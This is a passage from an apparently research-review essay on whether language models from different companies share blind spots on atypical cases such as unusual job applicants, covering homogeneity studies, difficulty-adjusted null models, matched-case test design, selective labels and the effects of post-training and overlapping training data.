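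People also give the same answers as one another, but less often than models do. Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples for 20 of the same categories around 2004. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' replies and 36% of the students' first answers. "Orange" was the first fruit listed by 14% of students, but it came up in only three of 828 replies from models. The students were much more uniform than the models when naming a country, because two-thirds of them named the United States and the models almost never did. The students were similar in age and nationality, so a broader group of people would probably have varied more.

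The models' second choices are also similar. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, they chose mustard 91% of the time. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan. Someone who asks several models for unusual candidates may get much the same short list from each.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied longer answers. The researchers gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They then converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. For example, most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

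In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that these scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2, but now say this is not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief, because they share a topic and a style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

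Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers about time still mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither study measured how often people would do so today. Parikh counted identical words, so his results avoid the problem with embeddings.

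### Models that depart from the crowd

Parikh also measured, in bits, how surprising each model's answers were given the other models' answers. Each extra bit means the answers were half as likely to come from the other models. Phi-4, a small open-weight model, scored highest at 5.3 bits, followed by Hermes 4 70B at 3.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 at 3.2. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most conventional answers, scoring 1.0, and most other assistants from the major companies scored below 2.

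Parikh checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 had given and found that seven were invalid, including "barometer" as a type of weather. Much of the variety in answers was also random. When Parikh set the models to give their most probable word every time, the answers from Phi-4, Hermes and DeepSeek all became more like those of the other models, though Phi-4 still differed the most. Claude Fable 5 differed from the others less often but more consistently. It named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, while most models said cheddar and apple.

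A model whose answers vary at random might pick an unusual applicant on one run and reject her on the next, while one that consistently differs from other models could pick her every time. Reasoning tends to reduce the variety of answers. Of the 25 models for which Parikh could turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

### Were any of these cases atypical?

None of the datasets above was chosen for atypical cases. They consist of exam questions, mathematics problems, hobbyists' puzzles, pairs of answers, factual claims, past events and open-ended requests. We therefore can't use the 60% agreement on Helm to estimate how often two models would both reject the ship's cook. The rate for applicants like her could be higher, if models rely on the same stereotypes, or it could be lower.

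Altered riddles come closer to testing atypical cases, since researchers deliberately wrote them as exceptions to a familiar pattern. Fascendini and colleagues found that all nine models they tested did worse on the altered riddles than on the originals. Most of the errors were trick answers, so two models that fail the same riddle have probably both given a trick answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that when two leading models, o3 and DeepSeek's R1, got altered puzzles wrong, they usually gave the answer to the original. These results suggest that models fail in the same way, but not that they fail on the same riddles. Two models that each get half of the riddles wrong could fail on the same half or on opposite halves.

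For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about details on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, and checked that each account had independent support. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts 52% of the time and only one on nearly all the other questions. Models tended to recall the account that appeared in more documents, so different models may well leave out the same one. But a rarely reported account is not the same as an atypical case. The models also had to answer from memory and may never have learned the account they left out, whereas a model that ignores a line in an application has that line in front of it.

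## How can a shared blind spot be told apart from a hard question?

Two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Suppose two models with nothing in common each get 10% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones wrong, and a test has equal numbers of each. Each model is wrong 40% of the time overall, so anyone who knows only that average would expect both to fail on 16% of the questions (0.4 × 0.4). But they both fail on 1% of the easy questions (0.1 × 0.1) and 49% of the hard ones (0.7 × 0.7), or 25% of the whole test.

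The correlation between the models' errors is 0.375, almost the same as the 0.38 that Chen found between models of different families on harder questions. A correlation of that size could therefore come entirely from mixing easy questions with hard ones.

### Adding difficulty to the null model

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection to the leaderboard findings, whose baselines treated all questions as equally hard. They built a new baseline from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. Its formula gives the chance that model j answers question i correctly:

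Pr(Y_ij = 1) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

Y_ij is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. θ_j is the model's ability, and a_i is the question's "discrimination", or how much ability matters on that question. d_i is the difficulty term, although a higher value makes the question easier. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. A model of average ability (θ = 0) has a 90% chance of answering correctly when d is 1.28 and a 30% chance when d is −0.52. A model with an ability of 1 would get the second question right 68% of the time if a is 1. Many researchers, as in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), write the sum as a(θ − b) instead, so that a higher b means a harder question.

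Jo and colleagues then subtracted the predicted chance from each result to get a residual. A model that misses a question it had a 30% chance of getting right has a residual of −0.3, and one that misses a question it had a 90% chance of getting right has a residual of −0.9. If two models' residuals rise and fall together across questions, the models agree more than their abilities and the questions' difficulty can explain. The residuals of the two unrelated models above have a correlation of zero, as they should.

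In their first experiment, the researchers applied this to answers from 72 models on Helm and 451 on Hugging Face, the same two leaderboards. The models looked strongly correlated under three baselines that ignored difficulty. When the formula included difficulty, the correlations shrank a great deal, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

One detail of the method matters for the finding that models pick the same wrong option. Jo and colleagues scored each answer option separately, so a model also earned credit for rejecting a wrong one. If most models fall for option B, the formula treats B as hard to reject, and their agreement on it no longer counts as excess. That is fair if B would tempt any test taker, but not if it tempts only language models. (Scoring whole questions instead gave similar results.)

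### Models too similar to measure

A low correlation in such an analysis does not prove that the models are independent, because the formula estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. Three copies of one model would all answer a given question correctly or all answer it incorrectly. The formula can fit this pattern perfectly by assigning extremely low difficulty to the questions they got right and extremely high difficulty to the rest. This leaves no unexplained errors to correlate, so the copies look independent.

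Jo and colleagues found this in real data in their second experiment. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models on Helm, they found hardly any excess correlation. As they added other companies' models, correlation appeared among the same OpenAI models, whose answers had not changed. They saw the same pattern with 57 simpler programs, none of them language models, that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests looked unrelated until the researchers added other kinds of program to the analysis.

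The Helm result therefore has two possible explanations. The models may be independent once we allow for question difficulty, or they may be so alike that their shared failures look like difficulty. Jo and colleagues could not determine which is true, but their Hugging Face results were clearer. When they allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the Hugging Face models fell into two clusters. These clusters matched who had built the models, rather than overall accuracy or a division between subjects such as mathematics and reading. The researchers concluded that some of the similarity among these models is real.

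### A null model that explains everything

Jo and colleagues proved that continuing to add topics, question formats and further kinds of ability to the null model can explain away any agreement between language models. For every possible pattern of right and wrong answers, there is a null model under which the language models are independent.

The proof gives every question a hidden type that specifies exactly which models will get it right. Three models need at most eight types, one of which is "all three wrong". Once we know a question is of this type, we learn nothing new about the other two models from the first one's failure, so the three are statistically independent. By a related theorem, the unexplained correlation between any two models shrinks to zero as null models become rich enough to fit the data. On both leaderboards, this correlation kept falling as the researchers allowed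 for up to 64 kinds of ability.

When all three models get a question wrong, that is a shared failure by definition, whether the cause is a blind spot or a hard question. Statistics on the models' answers can't settle which it is, so the analyst has to decide which causes of agreement shouldn't count as evidence of a blind spot. Jo and colleagues recommend basing that decision on theory, choosing a varied set of models and questions, and checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable null models.

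Methods that don't use an answer key face the same difficulty. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) gives a formula for estimating shared error among automated judges, but the formula assumes that a single common factor accounts for that error. According to the paper, this assumption is untestable, and models built on the same base model are likely to violate it.

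The definition of a blind spot suggests that an atypical case that models get wrong should count as a hard question, rather than a shared blind spot, only if a knowledgeable person with the same file would also get it wrong. Difficulty therefore has to be measured by how well people do.

### Hard for people or hard for models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models on whether one statement followed from another. It measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 people who had already labeled it disagreed. Independent judges with the same error rates as the models at each level of difficulty would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the nine models reached 72%. With three levels of difficulty, difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall. With ten levels, it accounted for between 13% and 34% across three sets of items.

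This is better evidence of a shared weakness than any raw correlation, but disagreement among people is a rough measure of difficulty, and the majority's label on contested items may be wrong. The paper also estimates that a panel of people provides as much information as four to six independent judges, about twice as much as the models. That comparison is biased in people's favor because the analysis drew their labels at random from a common pool, which hides any tendency of some people to make the same mistakes as one another.

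Other research finds that different things are hard for people and models. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 candidate questions. Across 19 types of question, the types that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects in pictures, which models did poorly. The researchers had written the questions to trip up models, so the reversal may be weaker on ordinary tasks.

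*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight people with 17 small open-weight models as graders of 1,600 news summaries. It used a formula related to the one above to account for each summary's quality and each grader's strictness, then looked at where the grades remained erratic. People and models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but barely on which were hard to grade (0.15). Models had particular trouble checking summaries against the facts of the article, and 75% of these judgments counted as hard for them, compared with 51% for people. However, erratic grades are not necessarily wrong, and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

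Test designers say a question shows "differential item functioning" when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly (*Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, 2025). A blind spot is much the same, with people as one group and models as the other. Changing only the language of a question can also shift its difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 48% of the items in a mathematics benchmark became significantly easier or harder for models, relative to other items, when the language was not English.

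Four near-identical versions of a spatial puzzle from Kelly and colleagues show what a shared blind spot can look like when difficulty stays almost constant. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced 11. Reviewers had checked that all four used the same logic and had clear answers, so general difficulty is a poor explanation. The example would be stronger if people had attempted the version that most models failed, but they attempted only one version of each question, and for this puzzle it was a different one.

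### Faulty questions

When every model misses a question, the question may be flawed. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) examined 15 exam questions that all 60 of its models got wrong. Most required choosing the "best" of several defensible answers. One question asked whether a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen or a joystick is a typical input device "guaranteed to comply with gaming devices". Other questions required rare knowledge, for example about casino systems, or several steps of reasoning.

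Answer keys can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Joint misses are especially likely to include such errors, since good models that reach the true answer will all be marked wrong. Anyone who finds a surprising joint miss should therefore check the key before concluding that the models are wrong.

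### A test with matched triples

A test for atypical cases can hold difficulty nearly constant by using each case three times. Here is how the test might look for the ship's cook who applies to be a data analyst.

| Version | Line added to the application | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Reject |
| Decisive | She built the forecasting system that stocks her employer's whole fleet | Interview |
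| Odd | She once cooked for a visiting king | Reject |

A model that rejects her in all three versions has ignored the decisive line. A model that interviews her in both the decisive and the odd versions is reacting to anything unusual, and without the odd version it would appear to have good judgment. The added lines should be similar in length and position. Some triples should also use decisive evidence against the case, such as the fact that a company's only large customer is owned by the founder's brother, so that a model can't do well by favoring yes.

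Parts of this design already exist. MedEinst, the set of altered patient stories from Chen and colleagues, has plain and decisive versions. So does *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), which has 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health. Clinicians wrote every case and changed as few details as they could to change the diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed 82% of the original cases correctly, but in 26% of those pairs it got the altered version wrong. The corresponding figures were 77% and 26% for GPT-5.4, and 55% and 50% for GLM-5.

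These failures include every kind of wrong diagnosis, not just repeats of the old one. In one setup, GPT-4o failed on 39% of the altered cases where it got the original right and 42% where it got the original wrong. A model that misdiagnoses about 40% of such patients, whether or not it got the original right, would produce almost the same figures, so the 39% does not show that GPT-4o was repeating its first diagnosis. To test for that, researchers need to record which wrong answer a model gives.

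Chen and Xiao (2026) created a counterpart to the odd version in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* by rewriting the résumés of 102 invented applicants without changing their qualifications. They made some wordier, turned lists into paragraphs, polished the prose, or imitated layout damage from file conversion. Llama-3.1-8B, the best of their small open-weight models, ranked the stronger of two applicants higher 78% of the time, but 30% of its comparisons changed when only the presentation did. Going from a tie to a slight preference counted as a change, so not all of these changes would affect who gets hired.

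*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) includes another useful control, pairs of equally qualified applicants. A sound judge should decline to choose between the applicants in each pair.

### Who decides the right answers

Models are poor at writing the triples. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models each tried to alter 150 medical cases just enough to change the correct answer. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) were valid. In 385 of the failures, the correct answer stayed the same, and in 175 the model rewrote too much of the case. Experts should therefore write the cases or at least check each one. Cases with known outcomes are better still, such as a real patient whose later tests confirmed an unlikely diagnosis.

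The test also needs a panel of knowledgeable people who did not write the cases. Each panelist should see only one version of any triple, since someone who saw all three would spot the added line by comparing them. The panel establishes whether the decisive line is noticeable and whether the odd line is irrelevant.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical advice from models, rewrote cases in a different tone and kept only those on which clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same. On one set of these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded uncertain. Because the clinicians' verdicts stayed the same, a change in the medical facts can't explain the fall.

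### Counting joint misses

Suppose three models judge 200 triples, and each model sees every version several times because a single run may go wrong by chance. Each model repeatedly misses the decisive evidence in 30% of the triples. If their misses were independent, all three would miss it in 2.7% of triples (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), or about five of the 200. Instead, all three miss it in 30 triples, or 15%.

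The standard error, which measures how much such a figure typically varies by chance, is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 10% and 20%, far above 2.7%.

This calculation assumes 200 separate cases. If the researchers had written only 20 stories and made ten near-copies of each, all the copies of a story might succeed or fail together. The standard error could then reach 8 points, and the result would no longer rule out independence. Chen and Xiao accounted for this by calculating their uncertainty over 17 occupations instead of treating every résumé as separate.

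Even with 200 separate cases, difficulty could produce nearly the same result. If each model missed 75% of the hardest third of the cases and 7.5% of the rest, it would miss 30% overall. Three such models would all miss the same 14% of cases even if nothing else connected their errors.

The human panel can distinguish a shared blind spot from a hard question. If people usually notice the decisive line in the 30 jointly missed cases, those cases are hard only for models, which share a blind spot. If most people miss it too, the writers hid the evidence too well. A fair comparison would also calculate the joint miss rate for groups of three people on the same cases, since people also miss some of the same things.

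A clear result would not explain why the models miss the same evidence, and it would apply only to the models, instructions and kinds of case tested. It also would not show how often the problem arises in practice, because the researchers chose how many atypical cases to include. If one application in 500 contained such a line, a joint miss rate of 15% would affect three applicants in 10,000.

### The outcomes nobody sees

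Real applicants' outcomes would be more convincing evidence, but an employer learns only how the people it hired turned out. The screening rule rejected all 50 unusual applicants, ten of whom would have excelled. Because the employer hired none of the 50, it cannot identify those ten from its records. It can calculate the rule's precision but not its recall.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it for machine learning in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), but medical researchers had studied a related problem, "verification bias", since at least 1983. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill, the records will misstate how well the doctors recognize the disease. The selective labels problem also affected *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), whose data included interview results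 only for applicants the firm had interviewed. The problem also limits audits required by law, which can't examine outcomes that never happened.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the problem. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, so a later test could still supply the answer. But a rejected applicant never does the job, so there is no performance to measure.

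Training a new model on past hires can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which learning only from accepted people produces models arbitrarily far from the right one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that people whom experts always reject never enter the data, so a model can only extrapolate to them from others.

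Atypical cases cause problems for most methods of filling the gap. Lenders use "reject inference", which estimates how rejected people would have done from accepted people with similar records. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) adapts the idea to fairness. But if nobody has ever hired a ship's cook as an analyst, there is no similar person to learn from. Unrecorded facts also cause problems when they influence both the decision and the outcome. To deal with this, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) calculates a range of possible results under stated assumptions instead of a single figure.

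Another approach uses differences between decision-makers. A lenient manager hires some people whom a strict one would reject, and their careers show what the strict manager would have missed. But the more widely decision-makers share a blind spot, the less evidence of it their records contain. If every manager relies on models that overlook the cook, nobody hires the cook, and there is no record of how the cook would have done.

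Experts can also estimate outcomes that nobody observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. When doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. Using expert estimates is better than treating these deaths as proof that the doctors were right, but the experts may share the beliefs that led to the decision. In hiring, the most direct solution is to interview, and sometimes hire, a random sample of the people the models rejected.

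### Errors nobody thought to test for

Matched triples can reveal only the kinds of oversight that their writers imagined. Other research looks for "unknown unknowns", cases where a model is confident but wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that confidently labels a white dog as a cat because of its training images. Such errors can't be found by looking for low confidence, so the paper's method searches different regions of the data, asks a person for the true labels, and uses the answers to decide where to look next.

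People can search for blind spots themselves. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a game by Attenberg and colleagues in which people hunted for a model's confident mistakes, and the mistakes they found formed patterns. In a method by Vandenhof, a program summarizes a model's confident predictions as simple rules, and people try to find exceptions. This suits atypical cases well, because someone who knows the shipping industry may think of exceptions to a rule such as "ship's cooks do not make good analysts" that no test designer would. Bansal and Weld added a reward for finding mistakes in new areas, so that people don't keep reporting variations of the same mistake.

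Even if a model's confidence is justified, it will be wrong in about one in ten of the cases where its stated confidence is 90%. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) therefore looks for groups of cases with more errors than that confidence predicts. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tests such methods on models whose true blind spots are known, counting how many of these each method finds and how many of its reported discoveries are false. Most of this work is on older classifiers, many of them for images, so it is uncertain how well the methods would work on current language models judging long documents.

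Looking for cases on which several models disagree takes less work, but it cannot find a shared blind spot, because models that miss the same evidence give the same answer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. A search for shared blind spots therefore has to include people checking the answers to a random sample of cases on which the models agree.

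Cases found by any such search also exaggerate the miss rate, because the searchers kept them after seeing a model fail. Writing new cases of the same kind and testing models that had no part in the selection would correct this. Kelly and colleagues came close to doing so, since 16 of their 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions.

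## Why would models from different companies overlook the same cases?

Matched cases and a human panel can show that models share a blind spot, but they can't show what causes it. The cause affects which remedy will work. For example, buying a model from a second company helps only if the cause is something that differs between the companies.

### One answer per question

Models can overlook the same cases without sharing a flaw if each gives only its most likely answer. Suppose one in ten former ship's cooks who apply for analyst jobs would excel, and nothing in their files shows which ones. Ten models correctly give every cook a 10% chance. If employers ask each model for its most likely verdict, all ten reject every cook and so miss 100% of those who would excel. If each model instead independently accepted cooks at random with a 10% probability, all ten would miss the same excellent cook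 only 35% of the time (0.9^10).

Giving the most likely answer is sensible for anyone who wants to be right as often as possible. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) illustrates this with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always guesses heads is right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses heads on 70% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

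The effect can be large in practice. In *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024) studied a commercial file that labels American voters by race. The labels come from software that is not a language model. It estimates a probability for each racial group and assigns the most likely one. In North Carolina, the file labeled 28.2% fewer voters as Black than had registered as Black. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 of those points, and picking the most likely group for the other 11.9. In Hawaii, where Asian voters are the largest group, the same rule led to an overcount of Asian voters. Dong and colleagues prove that the bias from picking the most likely group remains even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, unless the software can identify everyone's group without error.

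Models can also overlook exceptions that aren't rare. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when the evidence barely separates two almost equally common outcomes, the most accurate classifier possible can predict one of them nearly every time.

Language models often behave as if they followed this rule even when told not to. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. It could describe the 70/30 split correctly, but that is a weak test because the instructions stated the figures.

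Their survey experiment is more informative. GPT-4o answered opinion questions as 100 invented Americans, and on average 46% of the combined answers would have had to change to match the real survey results. When GPT-4o instead estimated in a single response how the public would split, that figure was only 22%. The model therefore had information about minority opinions that its individual answers left out.

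The rule of giving the most likely answer can't explain every shared miss. If the line about the forecasting system should raise the cook's chance from 10% to 80%, the most likely verdict becomes "interview", and a model that still rejects her has made a different mistake. The altered pictures are also cases of this kind, since the bird plainly has three legs. Asking the models for a probability would show whether the rule caused a given miss. If they still put the cook's chance at 10%, the rule did not cause them to reject her.

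### What people write about

A model may also overlook something because its training text rarely mentioned it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of a trivia question. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

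The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so the documents probably caused the difference. People who could see the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't simply harder.

Larger models retain more rare facts. When Pan and colleagues asked the questions about disputed details, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave both accounts 5% of the time on average, compared with 52% for the best model. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that improvements tend to concentrate on facts that the training text mentions often.

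Rarity should matter less when the decisive fact is in the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model a relevant document reduced its dependence on what it had seen in training. The cook's application mentions the forecasting system, so the model needs only enough background knowledge to recognize its value. If an employer added a sentence explaining why such a system is impressive and the model still rejected her, missing knowledge would be an unlikely cause.

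Unusual things may be common in text because people seldom state the obvious. This tendency to mention unusual things more often than they occur is called reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) links it to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), text underrepresents likely events and overrepresents unlikely ones, but hardly ever mentions impossible ones. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased toward describing bananas as green, presumably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow.

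This bias may be weaker in larger models. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM for the typical colors of objects. They concluded in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

Training text may lead models to overrate some unusual applicants and overlook others. Journalists often write about dropouts who found giant companies, so a model may overrate dropouts with business plans. Hardly anyone writes about cooks who become analysts, so a model may overlook a cook who could do an analyst's job. If text frequency is the main cause of these errors, models should overlook obscure kinds of exception and overrate celebrated ones. Finding that they overlook both kinds equally would show that text frequency is not the main cause.

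### Raters who prefer the familiar

Post-training could add a preference for the ordinary. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the people who rate models' answers favor familiar text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people like what they have seen before and are more likely to believe what is easy to read.

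The argument starts with the reward that a rater's judgment gives to answer y when the prompt is x:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit, and π_ref is the probability that the base model gives that answer, which serves as a measure of familiarity. α is the weight that raters place on familiarity, and ε is noise. Developers then train the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model.

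Without typicality bias, the best assistant under these aims gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r_true/β). The familiarity term adds a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is simply π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying the two gives:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters give familiarity any weight, γ is greater than one. Suppose two answers have equal merit, the base model gives the more familiar one a probability of 90% and the other 10%, and α equals β, so that γ is two. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.01, which become about 99% and 1% when rescaled to add up to 100%. Two such models answering independently would both leave out the less familiar answer 81% of the time before post-training and about 98% after it.

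The calculation assumes that the answers have equal merit, but the cook with the decisive line deserves an interview, so that answer is better. In the formula, a large enough advantage in merit can outweigh familiarity, but when γ is two, the advantage must be twice as large (β ln 81 instead of β ln 9) before the right answer becomes more likely.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias using 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The answer that was more probable under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. An answer's chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in familiarity went from one standard deviation below average to one above. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable, so some of this apparent bias could be good judgment. The estimate also uses average probability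 per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, so we can't substitute the estimated α directly into the formula for γ.

A reward for accuracy alone could narrow answers just as much. Suppose developers give a model one point for each correct verdict, and 90% of applicants of a certain kind should be rejected. "Reject" then earns 0.9 points on average and "interview" earns 0.1. If β is 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of "reject" by exp(0.8/0.2), or about 55. This turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 490 to 1, even if raters have no preference for typical answers. Questions with many correct answers can distinguish the two explanations, because typicality bias favors "oak" over other trees and a reward for accuracy does not.

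### Tests of post-training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) suggests that raters' preferences are at most part of the cause. The study followed Olmo 3, a family of open models, through each stage of post-training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

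| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating examples | Learning from preferences | Rewards for correct answers | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In both versions that imitated examples, the imitation stage removed more variety than the two later stages combined. The Think version, which lost the most at that stage, had learned from the outputs of just two other models. The comparison is imperfect because developers built the Instruct version from a partly trained Think version. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. When only correct answers were counted, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on a test of following instructions.

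Jang and colleagues found a similar narrowing in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe its post-training as imitation without human preference ratings. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and the preference stage reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that imitation can even make answers too varied, depending on the model and the data. The training examples therefore seem to matter at least as much as the method.

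The success of Zhang and colleagues' remedy doesn't settle the question either. They ask a model for several answers with their probabilities, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as asking for all the answers. Either request should help whenever a model can produce more answers than it usually gives, whatever caused the narrowing.

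These tests all measure how models produce answers, but an employer uses a model to judge people. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested how two families of small open models write and judge very short stories. Post-training made the writing more predictable to an outside model, by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, post-training raised their preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point. A rise of about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most.

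This result counts against the idea that post-training teaches models to judge unusual cases harshly, but choosing between stories is very different from choosing between applicants. The next section covers a more relevant comparison of ten base and post-trained models in hiring.

### The same ingredients

Even if post-training narrows every model's answers, the models will overlook the same things only if they narrow toward the same answer. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of attempts, but models from five other families favored 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. The group was therefore fairly varied even though each model was predictable. In Parikh's study, by contrast, almost every model answered "oak" when asked to name a tree, so something must have led those models to the same favorite.

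Models from different companies may overlook the same cases because their training text overlaps. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections of English text that different groups had assembled separately. They ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each collection, and the rankings for any two collections had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.97. So even companies that gather their web pages separately probably have few documents about the same facts. These collections date from 2022 or earlier, though, and companies may now add more private or specialized data.

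Models also learn from one another. Olmo 3's reasoning examples came from two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and its Instruct version also learned from answers by several OpenAI models. Someone who chose Olmo to avoid those companies might still get some of their models' habits.

A small set of examples can give a model a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stock story, with a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Any other developer who trained on those stories could give its model the same habit.

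Nik Khah and Bahreini found direct evidence that post-training can move separate model families in the same direction. They measured how much more familiar each story was to a post-trained model than to its base version. These differences correlated between the two families at 0.68 on one set of stories and 0.80 on the other. Shared training examples could explain this, but so could separate groups of raters with the same tastes.

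Training on model outputs does not necessarily make models more and more alike. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reviews theoretical work on models that learn from earlier models' outputs over many generations. The models inevitably lose variety if those outputs replace human text each time, but training can remain stable if developers add the outputs to the human text.

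Some of the errors that models share may come from people. Spiro compared the average forecasting errors of people and language models in five subject areas. For questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models learned biases already present in human writing. But the correlation is based on only five subject areas, and part of it would arise anyway because Spiro subtracted the same outcomes from both sets of forecasts.

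A stronger test would be to train several models on text and examples that overlap as little as possible. If those models still missed the same atypical cases, overlap in their training data could not be the main cause.

### Similar internal representations

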